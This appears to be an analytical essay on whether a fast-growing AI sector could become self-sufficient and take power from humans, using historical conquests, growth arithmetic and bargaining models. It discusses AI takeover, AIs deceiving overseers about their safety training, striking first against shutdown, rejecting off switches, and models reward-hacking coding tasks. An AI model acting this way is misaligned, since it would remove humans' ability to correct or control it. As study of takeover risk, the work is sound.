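These estimates are for how fast an automated economy could grow once machines can do all the work. But Lee didn't think a robot with all the necessary human abilities was close, and he thought it would then take 10–20 years to get from such a robot to the huge numbers required.

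The fastest route would avoid conventional robots. Cotra thinks superintelligent AIs might direct laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Kokotajlo argues that extremely fast growth is physically possible, since grass can double in a few weeks and algae in a few hours. Plants show that self-copying machinery can run on sunlight, water and common elements, but not that it can make computer chips. Lee accepted that sufficiently capable AI would probably find a way to run its own supply chain, though he thought it might need a new kind of technology that took decades to develop.

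### Automating the last jobs

AIs could have every skill on Cotra's list and still not be self-sufficient. If people died while they were still building and maintaining the power plants, the AIs might not be able to make enough robots to take over before the grid failed. Whether AIs could survive without people therefore depends partly on how much of the work people have already handed over to them.

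Cotra thinks that once AI can do every step of its own production, competition will push AI companies, fabs and equipment makers to automate quickly, because automation is faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years, since the AI industry adopts new technology quickly and sells less to ordinary consumers than more heavily regulated industries do. If a supplier were slow to automate, an AI company could take over that part of the work itself.

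This is convincing for most of the supply chain but less so for the last few jobs. A company that pays someone $50,000 a year to unload trucks at an otherwise automatic plant has little reason to spend millions to replace that worker. Lee expects many companies to stop there, with specialised machines doing nearly everything and a person carrying parts or making repairs. Freitas and Gilbreath thought the main advantage of a factory without any people was that it could go where there were no workers to hire, which is a good reason to build one on the Moon but not in a place where workers are available.

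Relying on people for the last few jobs would barely slow growth. Binder points out that if machines did 19 of every 20 tasks, workers could move to the remaining one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. The AI sector could therefore become enormous and still be unable to survive without human workers.

General-purpose robots could change this, because nobody would have to design a machine for each leftover job. The company with the truck could buy the same $30,000 robot as everyone else and have it learn to unload. Firms would also have more reason to replace the last person as the rest of the line becomes more valuable, according to Patel's O-ring argument. This is why Lee watches humanoid robots especially closely, and he said a rapid rise in their numbers would be a sign that he was wrong.

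It might be hard to tell when the last job that needed a person had gone. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the first stage of independence "adequacy", when machines can keep an industry going without people, however badly. Farming is nowhere near it, because the tractors would sit idle if people stopped working on farms today. An industry that had only just reached adequacy would still work much better with people, so no company would send them all home to test whether it could run without them. The AI sector could become self-sufficient through thousands of ordinary decisions to buy robots, while millions of people still worked in it.

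## Whether faster growth would give the AI sector power over humans

An AI sector that still needed people for its last few jobs could already be far larger than the human economy. In the 2025 interview with Erdil and Besiroglu, Patel relayed Kokotajlo's worry about what such a sector could do. Kokotajlo was willing to suppose that AIs would stay in human supply chains and order their components from Alibaba, the Chinese online marketplace. He wanted to know when they would have enough robots to exceed humans in physical power. If their part of the economy had been growing much faster than the rest, they might then be able to take over the government, regardless of who supplied their parts.

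Erdil conceded much of this. He expects AI eventually to do most of the work in the economy and to be much more powerful than people, and he said that AIs could probably take over if they somehow all decided to. He doubted that they would want to, or that they would act together. Kokotajlo thinks a takeover could require much less than all AIs deciding on it, and he draws much of his evidence from history.

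### Cortés and his allies

In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, hoping to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, stresses how much Cortés relied on local people. He lost Spaniards in the fighting but gained allies among the Aztecs' subjects and enemies. The most important was Tlaxcala, an independent state at war with the Aztecs, which joined him in September 1519. He then took the emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlán, and ruled through him until the inhabitants drove the Spaniards out. Cortés retreated to Tlaxcala and gathered more allies. For the final assault in May 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so roughly 1% of his army was Spanish. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these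 allies and ruled them too.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo argued that an AI could take over without first becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined. The talk described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings allies for the next fight, so a conqueror can start small. An AI that depended on people for physical work could recruit some of them instead of fighting all of them. Kokotajlo imagines a war between two groups of humans in which the side with AI advisers wins, and the advisers are the real rulers by the end.

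### The East India Company

The East India Company is a closer parallel because it was a business. English merchants founded it in 1600, and for about 150 years it mostly traded, usually with the permission of Indian rulers. When it went to war with the Mughal Empire in the 1680s, it lost and had to ask for a pardon. But the empire broke up in the decades after 1707, and in Bengal some of the ruler's commanders and bankers wanted to replace him. In 1757 about 3,000 Company soldiers, roughly two-thirds of them Indian, defeated his much larger army at Plassey after one of his commanders secretly agreed to hold back his troops.

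In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The taxes paid for soldiers, who won more territory, which brought in more taxes. Indian bankers lent money for the campaigns. By the early nineteenth century the Company had an army of around 200,000, most of them Indians. The Company came to depend more on Indians as it gained power over them.

This dependence gave Indians a way to resist, but only if enough of them refused to serve at the same time. In 1857 much of the Company's Bengal army rebelled. The rebellion failed partly because other Indian troops, many of them from Punjab, fought for the British. An AI sector that needed hundreds of thousands of human workers could be similarly vulnerable, but a strike might not matter unless most of them joined it.

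### What the conquests leave out

People tend to remember the conquests that succeeded, but Kokotajlo denied that he had picked only successes. He argued that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and that both fell within about fifteen years. When asked about failures, he guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen Spanish parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Most of those parties never found an empire, so their failures don't show how often a small force would lose to one. The Spaniards' own accounts may also be an unreliable guide to why they won, since Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that they recast the conquest as a just war and belittled the people they conquered.

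Matthew Barnett and others objected that Kokotajlo had given too little weight to disease. Smallpox killed many people in Mexico between the Spaniards' flight from Tenochtitlán and their return. In the Inca empire, it had killed the emperor and set off a civil war before Francisco Pizarro arrived with 168 soldiers. People in most of Africa had more resistance to such diseases, and Europeans did not conquer most of the continent until the late nineteenth century.

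Kokotajlo at first accepted that such conquests might require a period of chaos, but changed his mind after reading three long history books. His best counterexample is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Afonso had no help from plague, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. But he took only strategic ports, not whole empires as Cortés and Pizarro did. The East India Company conquered most of India without a plague, though only after the Mughal Empire had fallen apart. Local divisions helped the conquerors in all of these cases, and humanity today also has many divisions.

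The conquests are also weak evidence about the effects of growth. Neither Cortés nor the Company began with the larger economy. They won with weapons, strategy and local allies, which suggests that a group can gain power without outgrowing the people it conquers. Growth can also fail to bring power. Japan and South Korea grew much faster than the United States for decades after the wars that ruined them, and neither gained power over it. Anyone who claims that growth would give an AI sector power over humans therefore needs to explain how.

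### From 2% to half

The simplest explanation is that a sector which keeps growing faster than everything else eventually becomes nearly all of the economy. Suppose the AI sector produces 2% of all output and grows by 60% a year, while the rest grows by 3%. The sector reaches half of the total when

(2/98) × (1.60/1.03)^t = 1,

which gives t = ln 49 / ln(1.60/1.03), or about 8.8 years. This table gives the times for other growth rates and shares:

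| AI sector's growth per year | Years to reach 10% | Years to reach 50% | Years to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| 30% | 7 | 17 | 26 |
| 10% | 26 | 59 | 93 |

If the AI sector grew 60% a year, it would take nearly four years to go from 2% to 10% of the economy, and ten more to reach 90%. Total growth would rise from 3% to about 4% in the first year, to 9% when the sector's share was a tenth, and to more than 30% when it was half. The human economy would also be about 30% larger by then, so people could be richer than ever even as their share of the economy fell below half.

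The starting share matters less than the growth rate. In April 2025 Besiroglu put spending on the AI build-out at less than 2% of GDP. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), cites spending on cloud infrastructure of about $410 billion a year, or roughly 0.4% of world GDP. Starting from 0.4% instead of 2% would delay the halfway point by less than four years.

The calculation assumes that the sector could keep growing by 60% a year, but growth could slow long before the ninth year if chips, electricity or customers ran short. It also assumes that the price of what AIs make stays the same relative to other prices, which is unlikely if they make a hundred times more of it.

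### Baumol's effect

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did in Mozart's time. Factory workers now produce far more per hour, and their wages have risen. Musicians' pay has to rise too, or they would find other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. The part of the economy where productivity grows fastest can therefore take a shrinking share of spending. American farms, for example, produce far more food than they did a century ago but account for only about 1% of GDP.

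The same could happen to AI. If buyers choose between what AIs produce and everything else with a constant elasticity of substitution σ, then

spending on AI / other spending ∝ (AI output / other output)^((σ−1)/σ).

The parameter σ measures how readily buyers replace other things with AI as AI gets cheaper. It is low when buyers need both, as a car needs both an engine and wheels.

After nine years, AI output would have reached half of the total at the old prices, having grown 49-fold compared with everything else.

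- If σ = 2, the exponent is 1/2. The spending ratio rises 7-fold, from 2:98 to 14:98, and AI's share is 12.5%.
- If σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1. The spending ratio falls 49-fold, and AI's share is about 0.04%.

With σ at 2, the AI sector would still reach half of all spending, but only after almost 18 years. With σ at 0.5, it would never reach half, however fast it grew. Most spending would go to the owners of whatever stayed scarce, such as land, mines and perhaps the work of human musicians.

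The value of σ would probably rise as AIs became able to do more kinds of work. An AI that can only write software needs people and machines to make its work useful, so σ may be low at first. Once AIs could also run mines, drive lorries and build houses, their output would replace much of what people make, and σ would be higher. As σ becomes very large, the exponent approaches 1 and the original arithmetic holds again. Baumol's effect is therefore a good reason to expect the AI sector's share to grow slowly while the sector still depends on people, but a weaker one once machines can do most human work.

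### Why GDP is a poor measure of power

Even if we correctly forecast the AI sector's share of GDP, we couldn't infer from it how much power the sector would have. Farming is about 1% of the American economy, but the rest would soon be in serious trouble if farmers stopped work. Armies usually cost a few per cent of a country's output and could overpower the rest of the country, though in most democracies they obey elected governments. An AI sector that ran the power grid and the army for 0.04% of spending could be more dangerous than one that produced half of all output by making films.

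Kokotajlo made a related argument about timing in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020). He is concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and he thinks it could easily come years before world output speeds up. To automate a large part of the economy, AI has to be cheaper than workers, and companies have to design products and build factories. But a single very capable AI might become the power behind a political faction even if it cost a million dollars a day to run, which is less than 0.0004% of a $100 trillion world economy over a year. If its safety training had failed, it might gain power without defeating anyone, just by persuading the authorities that the training had worked, at a time when many respected people already believed so.

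Kokotajlo found a precedent in the European empires. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't pick up much until around 1850. World totals can hide what is happening in the leading countries, though. In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries would be a better measure, but thought that most of his points still applied. He also accepted that the point of no return might come years after growth speeds up. His argument is a good reason not to treat ordinary GDP growth as reassuring, but it doesn't establish when we should worry.

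A lead in technology may matter more than a lead in output. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that several times in the past 300 years, the leading country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. If progress ran 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of between four months and three years would give the same advantage as a 30-year lead would have given then. No country got 30 years ahead. Britain tried to keep its new machines and know-how at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled them out. Kokotajlo thinks an AI company could keep secrets more easily than a whole economy can.

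The leader could stay ahead even if its rivals together invented more. Suppose one company makes 12 discoveries a year and keeps them secret, while nine rivals make 10 each and publish half. After a year, the leader can use its own 12 and the 45 its rivals published, or 57. Each rival can use its own 10 and the 40 the other eight published, or 50. Each rival is behind, even though together they made more than seven times as many discoveries as the leader. This depends on the leader sharing little, which would be hard for an AI sector that earned its money by selling its best technology to everyone.

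### Outgrowing the world by selling to it

Trade might still help the AI sector more than it helps its customers. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, looks at how a leader might come to dominate without attacking anyone. Davidson expects that once AI can do all human work, growth could keep getting faster, because more output would pay for more AIs and robots, which would produce more output. In one simple version,

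Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size and k sets the pace. Suppose one economy starts at 2 and another at 1, and k is 0.025. After 10 years they are at 4 and 1.3, and after 19 years they are at 40 and 1.9. Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the larger one would still be twice as large.

A faster-growing AI sector would outgrow the human economy only if the two grew separately, because trade would speed up growth in both. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it cut itself off, the rest of the world could keep trading and outgrow it. Davidson concluded that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output before it could leave the others behind. An AI sector with 10% of output would face the same obstacle if it broke away and the human economy still had capable AI of its own. Once the sector passed half, it would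 stay ahead even if a break cut both sides' output by two-thirds. It could also threaten to leave to get better terms.

In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Kokotajlo thought a single company might do so if it alone had superintelligent AI. In his scenario, the company sells software, drugs and entertainment, and uses the income to buy raw materials and hire workers to build a robot industry that can expand by itself. It trades with the whole world until it is larger than the rest of the world's economy, and by then it no longer needs the money.

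Davidson's figures show how fast that industry would have to grow. He imagined a company that buys $1 trillion of factories and machines, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company kept its lead in AI for another nine months and its factories doubled every month, it would end up with $512 trillion. But he expected that soon after AI reached human level, factories would take about a year to double, and at that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion. He later thought faster doubling was more plausible if AI software had already improved enormously by then.

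Suppliers and governments could also claim part of the gains. Davidson pointed out that ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, could wait six months and deal with a rival AI company instead, and that the German government could tax robots built in Germany. Kokotajlo replied that a company with superintelligent AI could buy ASML, hire its staff or hack its computers. He added that European colonisers had built many mines and railways on African, American and Indian land, often through peaceful trade, and that this had not left the local people in charge. Governments could tax robot factories only while they were still able to enforce payment.

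### RAND's model

Sytsma's RAND report tests more formally when an early lead in AI would last. It models two rival blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can do any work that humans can. The model tracks the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI, in how widely it uses AI, and in its hardware. If we leave out the hardware and the initial head start, the gap in quality, x, and the gap in use, z, change at the rates

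x′ = λ₁x + βz

z′ = ρx + λ₂z.

Negative values of λ₁ and λ₂ mean that the gaps would close by themselves, for example because the follower copies the leader. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, and ρ measures how much better AI leads to wider use. Even when both λs are negative, the lead grows if

βρ > λ₁λ₂.

In one of Sytsma's examples, β and ρ are both 0.9 and both λs are −0.2. The product of β and ρ (0.81) is greater than the product of the λs (0.04), so the leader pulls further ahead, although each gap would close without the other. In another example, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both λs are −0.25. The follower catches up because the product of β and ρ (0.005) is less than the product of the λs (0.0625). In the full model, the leader can also stay ahead by spending its extra income on hardware that the follower can't afford.

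Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different values, and the blocs converged in about 20% of them. In 39–62%, depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly investment responded, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. To do that, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. In the remaining runs, the gap was growing but still modest after 20 years, with the leader about 30% richer on average.

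Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had AI progress that sped itself up, meaning that λ₁ was positive. But Sytsma drew λ₁ uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so it was positive in more than 60% of all runs. The percentages therefore depend heavily on the chosen ranges, and we shouldn't read them as the probability that one side will dominate.

The simulations are more informative about when a follower could still act. Sytsma let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer, with measures such as restricting the leader's access to advanced chips. Medium-strength measures prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of the cases without self-accelerating AI progress, but in only 6% of the cases with it. Acting earlier helped in both sets of cases.

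Both blocs in the model are human societies with AI, and the model leaves out any loss of control over the AI. Sytsma also stresses that such an economic lead doesn't mean the leader could force others to obey. If we treat the AI sector as the leader and the human economy as the follower, the model supports Kokotajlo's view that a small lead could become too large to close. But it doesn't show whether the sector would use that lead against people, or whether its human owners could still direct it.

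### All AIs and all young people

Erdil first replied to Kokotajlo's argument by saying that we can't predict what an actor will do from its power alone. The United States could easily invade Guatemala, he said, but it doesn't. Patel thought this was because it has little to gain, and that history has many examples of powerful actors that did not hold back. The East India Company could have kept trading with the Mughals, but it seized territory instead. Whether AIs would gain more by taking than by trading is a separate question from whether humans would keep control. In Erdil's example, Guatemala's safety depends on what the United States decides. If people similarly depended on the restraint of a much stronger AI sector, they would have lost control even if it never harmed them.

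Erdil also doubted that AIs would act as a united group, any more than young people do. Young people differ in wealth, politics and nationality, and many of them care about their parents. AIs could be just as divided if they worked for competing companies and governments. But young people come to hold nearly all the important jobs within fifty years without conspiring against the old, so the comparison also suggests that humans could lose power to AIs that never united against them.

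Patel answered that AIs should coordinate more easily than young people do, because they are often copies of each other and have less trouble dealing with each other than with people. Copies could share goals and predict one another's decisions, but they would not always be on the same side. In Anthropic's office market, agents on the same model haggled against each other because they were working for different people. Identical AIs with different instructions can compete, at least while they follow those instructions. If they shared a hidden goal of their own, their owners' rivalry would matter much less.

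AIs might not need to be united to take over. While Cortés was in Tenochtitlán, the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his army. Pizarro's men fought a civil war while conquering Peru. The locals lost anyway, and Kokotajlo expects that AIs could likewise take over while competing fiercely with each other. He was surprised that no local ruler had managed to play the Spaniards off against one another, and couldn't fully explain it. People today would have one advantage over the Aztecs, because they build the AIs and can look for ways to divide them before any conflict begins.

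Erdil doubted a takeover mainly because today's AIs don't seem to want one. Patel mentioned an OpenAI paper in which models planned, in their written reasoning, to cheat on coding tasks. Erdil compared them to students who find the answer key on the back of the test. He is right that this proves little, because cheating on a test is very different from plotting against humanity. But good behaviour by AIs that couldn't win a conflict is also limited evidence of what stronger ones would do. The East India Company, for example, went back to trading for more than sixty years after losing its war with the Mughals, before turning to conquest.

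## Whether a stronger AI sector would keep trading or take

Besiroglu expected humans and AIs to reach a negotiated settlement rather than go to war. He told Patel that people who predict a war assume that different goals lead to fighting, which he thinks is naive. People with different goals deal with each other all the time, because fighting destroys some of what both sides want. Even a much stronger side can use its strength to get a better deal instead of fighting.

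Matthew Barnett, his colleague at Mechanize, has made this argument at more length. Barnett imagines an AI that wants nothing but paperclips. It could get a job and spend its wages on paperclips, and the more capable it was, the more it would earn. To take over the world, it would have to plot in secret, recruit allies and risk destruction if anyone found out. Even an AI that could probably win might therefore get more paperclips by working. Barnett adds that weak humans would be easy to defeat but would also pose little threat, so an AI would have less reason to fight them.

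Erdil similarly argued that AIs that already earned nearly all the income in the economy would gain little by taking the rest. If the AI sector were 50 times the size of the human economy, seizing everything people produce would add only 2% to its output. A sector that doubled every year would lose more than that if a war delayed its growth by a month.

This assumes that a war would cause some delay, which might not be true if AIs could win within hours. It also values land and sunlight based on what people produce with them, but AIs might produce far more. In the earlier example, a field that yielded $1,000 of crops was worth $5,000 under solar panels.

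Patel was more worried about what a settlement might contain. China's Qing dynasty came to terms with Britain in the Opium Wars. Those terms may have been better for China than fighting on, but they were worse than never having dealt with the British.

### What a bargain can share

Political scientists have a simple model of why most disputes don't end in war. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies it to humans and AIs. Suppose two sides dispute resources worth 100, and a war would destroy resources worth 20. If each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, each expects to get 40 from a war. Both would therefore do better with any split that gives each of them more than 40.

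A bargain is also possible when one side is much stronger. If AIs had a 90% chance of winning, they would expect 72 from a war and people would expect 8. Both would do better under any split that gave the AIs between 72 and 92. The model therefore predicts peace, but people might keep only slightly more than 8. If AIs were certain to win and a war destroyed nothing, people would have nothing to offer that AIs couldn't take.

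In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational sides ever fight if a better bargain is always available. One of his answers was that each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to bluff. If both sides in the even contest thought they had a 70% chance of winning, each would expect 56 from a war, and no split of 100 can give both of them 56.

Goldstein thinks humans and AIs would be especially likely to misjudge each other. They have never fought, so neither has a record to learn from. Test scores are a poor guide to how an AI would do in a conflict, and many people might refuse to believe that software could beat them.

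Fearon also considered stakes that the two sides can't divide, such as a holy site. He thought these rarely explain wars, because the side that gives up the site can usually accept something else in return.

His remaining answer was the commitment problem. A deal that both sides want can fail because one of them will later be strong enough to break it and cannot now commit to keeping it. This can cause a war even if neither side is mistaken, and the problem is especially hard to avoid when one side is quickly getting stronger.

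### A promise the stronger side won't keep

Robert Powell, another political scientist, showed that a large, fast shift in power can make peace fail in this way. Take two periods, with a prize worth 1 in each. A side that wins a war in the first period gets both prizes. Humans would win with probability 0.8 now but only 0.1 later, and fighting costs each side 0.1 a period. If humans fight now, they can expect

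2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.4.

If they keep the peace, the most that AIs can offer them now is the whole of the first prize, or 1. In the second period, AIs could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, so they would leave humans at most 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.2 = 1.2

to humans, and they do better by fighting now. AIs would gladly promise them more of the second prize, but they would have no reason to keep the promise once they were stronger.

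If humans' later chance of winning were 0.5, AIs could get only 0.4 by fighting in the second period. Humans could then keep up to 0.6, so peace could be worth up to 1.6 to them, and a bargain would be possible. With these costs of fighting, peace is possible only if humans' later chance of winning is at least 0.3.

In this example, the humans start the war because they are losing power. They might start it by ordering companies to shut down every advanced AI. AIs that expected such an order might act first. Goldstein mentions Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to stop Iraq from building a bomb. Some scholars also think Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from becoming stronger. Germany was Russia's largest trading partner at the time, so heavy trade doesn't guarantee peace.

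The speed of the shift can matter more than its size. Suppose there are eight periods and humans again start with a 0.8 chance of winning. Fighting at once is worth 8 × 0.7 = 5.6 to them. If their chance drops to 0.1 after the first period and stays there, peace is worth at most 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4, so they fight. If it instead falls by 0.1 each period, reaching 0.1 only in the last, peace can be worth up to 6, and they have no reason to fight. They could keep the whole prize for four periods and then 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 of it, so they would lose most of it without a war.

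Goldstein expects AI's power to grow in jumps, because larger models sometimes gain new abilities suddenly and AIs may do more of the work of improving AI. He suggests capping increases in what AIs can do. Humans and AIs would find it hard to agree on a cap, because any compromise that let AIs improve a little would also strengthen their hand in renegotiating it. They would also find it hard to agree on an off switch, because AIs that accepted one would be weaker in every later negotiation.

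Peaceful trade would make peace the better choice for humans if it added more than 0.1 to the prize in each of the two periods. If it added exactly 0.1 in each period, peace would be worth up to 1.4 to them, the same as fighting.

Humans may also be less likely to start such a war than the example suggests, because they would have to notice the shift in time, agree on what to do and give up their income from AI. But if they delayed, they would face the AIs later from a weaker position.

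### The paperclip maker and the zinc

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) asks what would restrain an AI that didn't care about human welfare. In his example, the AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it, and humans can then choose whether to punish a theft. The AI does best if it steals and isn't punished, next best if it buys, and worst if it steals and is punished.

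Humans will punish a theft only if the punishment costs them less than the theft. Suppose an AI could buy zinc from humans or steal it, and the theft would cost them $10 million. If cutting off the AI's electricity would cost them $2 million, the AI can expect to be cut off for stealing, so it buys the zinc. If cutting it off would black out a city and cost $50 million, the AI can steal the zinc and expect to get away with it.

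Thompson then makes the AI too powerful to punish, but gives it equally powerful rivals. People can move some of their mines and workshops to a rival's territory if their local AI takes too much. A patient AI would therefore "skim", taking some of their zinc but leaving enough that they stay.

A lone AI, with no rivals for people to flee to, has a different reason for restraint. If it takes everything, people have no reason to produce much next year. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain why a secure dictator taxes people instead of robbing them. Suppose stealing everything brings the AI 10 now and 2 in every later period, while taxing brings it 5 every time. If it values 1 next period as much as δ now, it does better to tax when

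δ × (10 − 2) ≥ 10 − 5,

or when δ is at least 0.625.

Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient enough to keep trading because it has no natural lifespan. But patience also depends on what the AI could do with the zinc today. An AI that could double its resources each period by investing them would value one unit next period at half a unit now, so it would steal. An AI whose owner planned to replace it next month would also have little reason to wait.

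In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to deal with people, so it doesn't care what they produce afterwards. People can respond by making only what they need to live on until the AI pays in advance for more. Thompson adapted this from the economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. If the zinc people supply is worth 10 to the AI on delivery and ignoring people is worth 6, the AI pays as long as its discount factor, δ, is at least 0.6. The model ends when the zinc arrives, so the AI can't take back its payment, and the model also assumes that the AI can't force people to work.

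The worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people can't impose effective sanctions, they can't escape to another AI, and the AI is short-sighted. Thompson concludes that a powerful AI with different goals would not necessarily bring catastrophe. This result is weaker than it may sound, because an AI that skims or taxes still takes the zinc without paying. Thompson also accepts that a lone AI might enslave people, and expects it to feed, educate and care for them to the extent that this raised their output. In that case, humans make no decisions in the model.

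The argument also depends on AIs wanting what people make. Taxing people yields more than stealing from them because people produce less after being robbed. But seizing a mine doesn't reduce the ore in it, so if robots could work the mine, an AI could take it without reducing its future supply. Thompson's reasoning therefore implies more protection for human work than for human property.

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing from people. It would have little reason to steal from them, but might still harm them with pollution or other side effects. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to do less harm. That would work only if they had something it wanted, which is unlikely if it already meets all its own needs.

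### Giving AIs something to lose

Thompson's first case depends on punishment, but punishment can't deter an AI that expects to lose everything anyway. The law professor Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein think this is the position of an AI whose goals differ from its owner's, because the owner can delete or retrain it at any time. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give both sides a choice between attacking and leaving the other alone. An attack means trying to disempower the other side permanently, and for humans that includes shutting the AI down. The payoffs are invented:

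| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against a hostile one. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

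A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. A right for AIs not to be deleted would be unreliable, since humans would lose something by honouring it and could later change their minds.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. If either side cheated, an ordinary court could deal with it. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and the two can keep trading until one attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

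That total leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just mean that more trades were needed. This is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade were worth 1% less than the one before, an endless series would be worth 3 / 0.01 = 300. The discount would have to be below 0.06% per trade for the total to exceed 5,000, which is plausible if the two sides trade thousands of times a day but not if they trade once a month.

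The model also assumes that an AI earns nothing after it wins. If it could instead earn 2.9 in each later round by working alone, each trade with humans would add only 0.1, and it would need 50,000 trades to make up for the 5,000 it could have seized. The prospect of future trade therefore deters AIs less as they become more self-sufficient.

Even when both sides would gain most from trade, each does better to attack if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights for AIs would help here too, by signalling that humans intend to keep trading. They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less violence between the two groups, and Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But a self-sufficient AI could do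 without people more easily than either side in these cases could do without the other.

Traders may also avoid cheating to protect their reputations. In the 2025 podcast *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Daniel Filan asked whether reputation would be enough without new rights for AIs. Salib answered that reputation works best in small groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly, while strangers in a large economy need courts to fall back on. Without new rights, even an AI with a good reputation would have no legal remedy if its owner emptied its account.

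Salib and Goldstein's proposal is meant for AIs of roughly human power, which could harm people but might lose a war. If the first AIs considered for rights were strong enough to win with almost no losses, they write, "We are dead either way." They also oppose giving AIs rights to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. Copying and self-improvement could cause the kind of sudden shift in power that makes bargains fail, and secrecy would make it harder for humans to judge how strong AIs were.

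The proposal also depends on human labor staying valuable. AIs might buy land or metal from people, but this would keep the peace only until they had bought what they wanted. After that, peace would depend largely on what AIs were short of. If they were short of chips, they could still gain by hiring people, who don't need chips to live. If they were short of energy, people's food and heating would use energy the AIs needed. Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

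### Honour among AIs

Barnett thinks human property could be safe even if AIs no longer needed human work, because AIs would rely on property law to deal with one another, and robbing people would weaken it. Each AI would also eventually become obsolete, so it would have reason to oppose a rule that the strong may rob the weak. Barnett compares future humans to retired people today, who couldn't defend their savings by force but rarely have to.

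Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting ours, just as people do business with a farmer without thinking him a thief for taking eggs from a hen. They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They say this arrangement clearly wouldn't last, even though nobody could predict how humans would end it.

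Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs might not need courts to trust each other. They might inspect each other's minds for dishonest plans, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. People couldn't join in, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

The comparison with hens leaves out how AIs would get their property. They would start out in an economy where people own nearly everything, so their property rights could depend on people's, whereas a farmer's title to a barn doesn't depend on what a hen owns. Suppose one AI rents a power station from a company that belongs to human pension funds, and another AI has lent the company money. If the first AI stops paying rent because the owners are human, the second may lose its loan, so it has a reason to defend the company's rights. AIs that planned to rob people would also have to agree on how to share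 what they took, and each would have to trust the others not to rob it next.

This is a good reason to expect AIs to hesitate, especially while they can't read each other's minds. Barnett expects their ability to coordinate to improve gradually, which would give people some warning. But AIs could eventually agree to honour the loan and cancel only the pension funds' shares. American courts made a similar distinction when they protected settlers' titles to land that the settlers or their government had taken from Native Americans. A rule that AIs may take from humans but not from each other would be at least as easy to state and follow. Barnett's argument about obsolescence is also weaker if old AIs can count on newer ones to see them as fellow AIs.

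### Wages and rent

AIs would save money by seizing the property of people who live on rent, but would lose money if they could no longer hire people who live by their work. Suppose AIs pay people $10 billion a year in rent for land and power stations, and hire people for work that would cost the AIs $2 billion a year more to do themselves. If they seized the property and lost the workers, their net gain would be $8 billion a year. A seizure that cost $400 billion in damage and broken contracts would take 50 years to pay for itself, while one that cost $8 billion would take a year.

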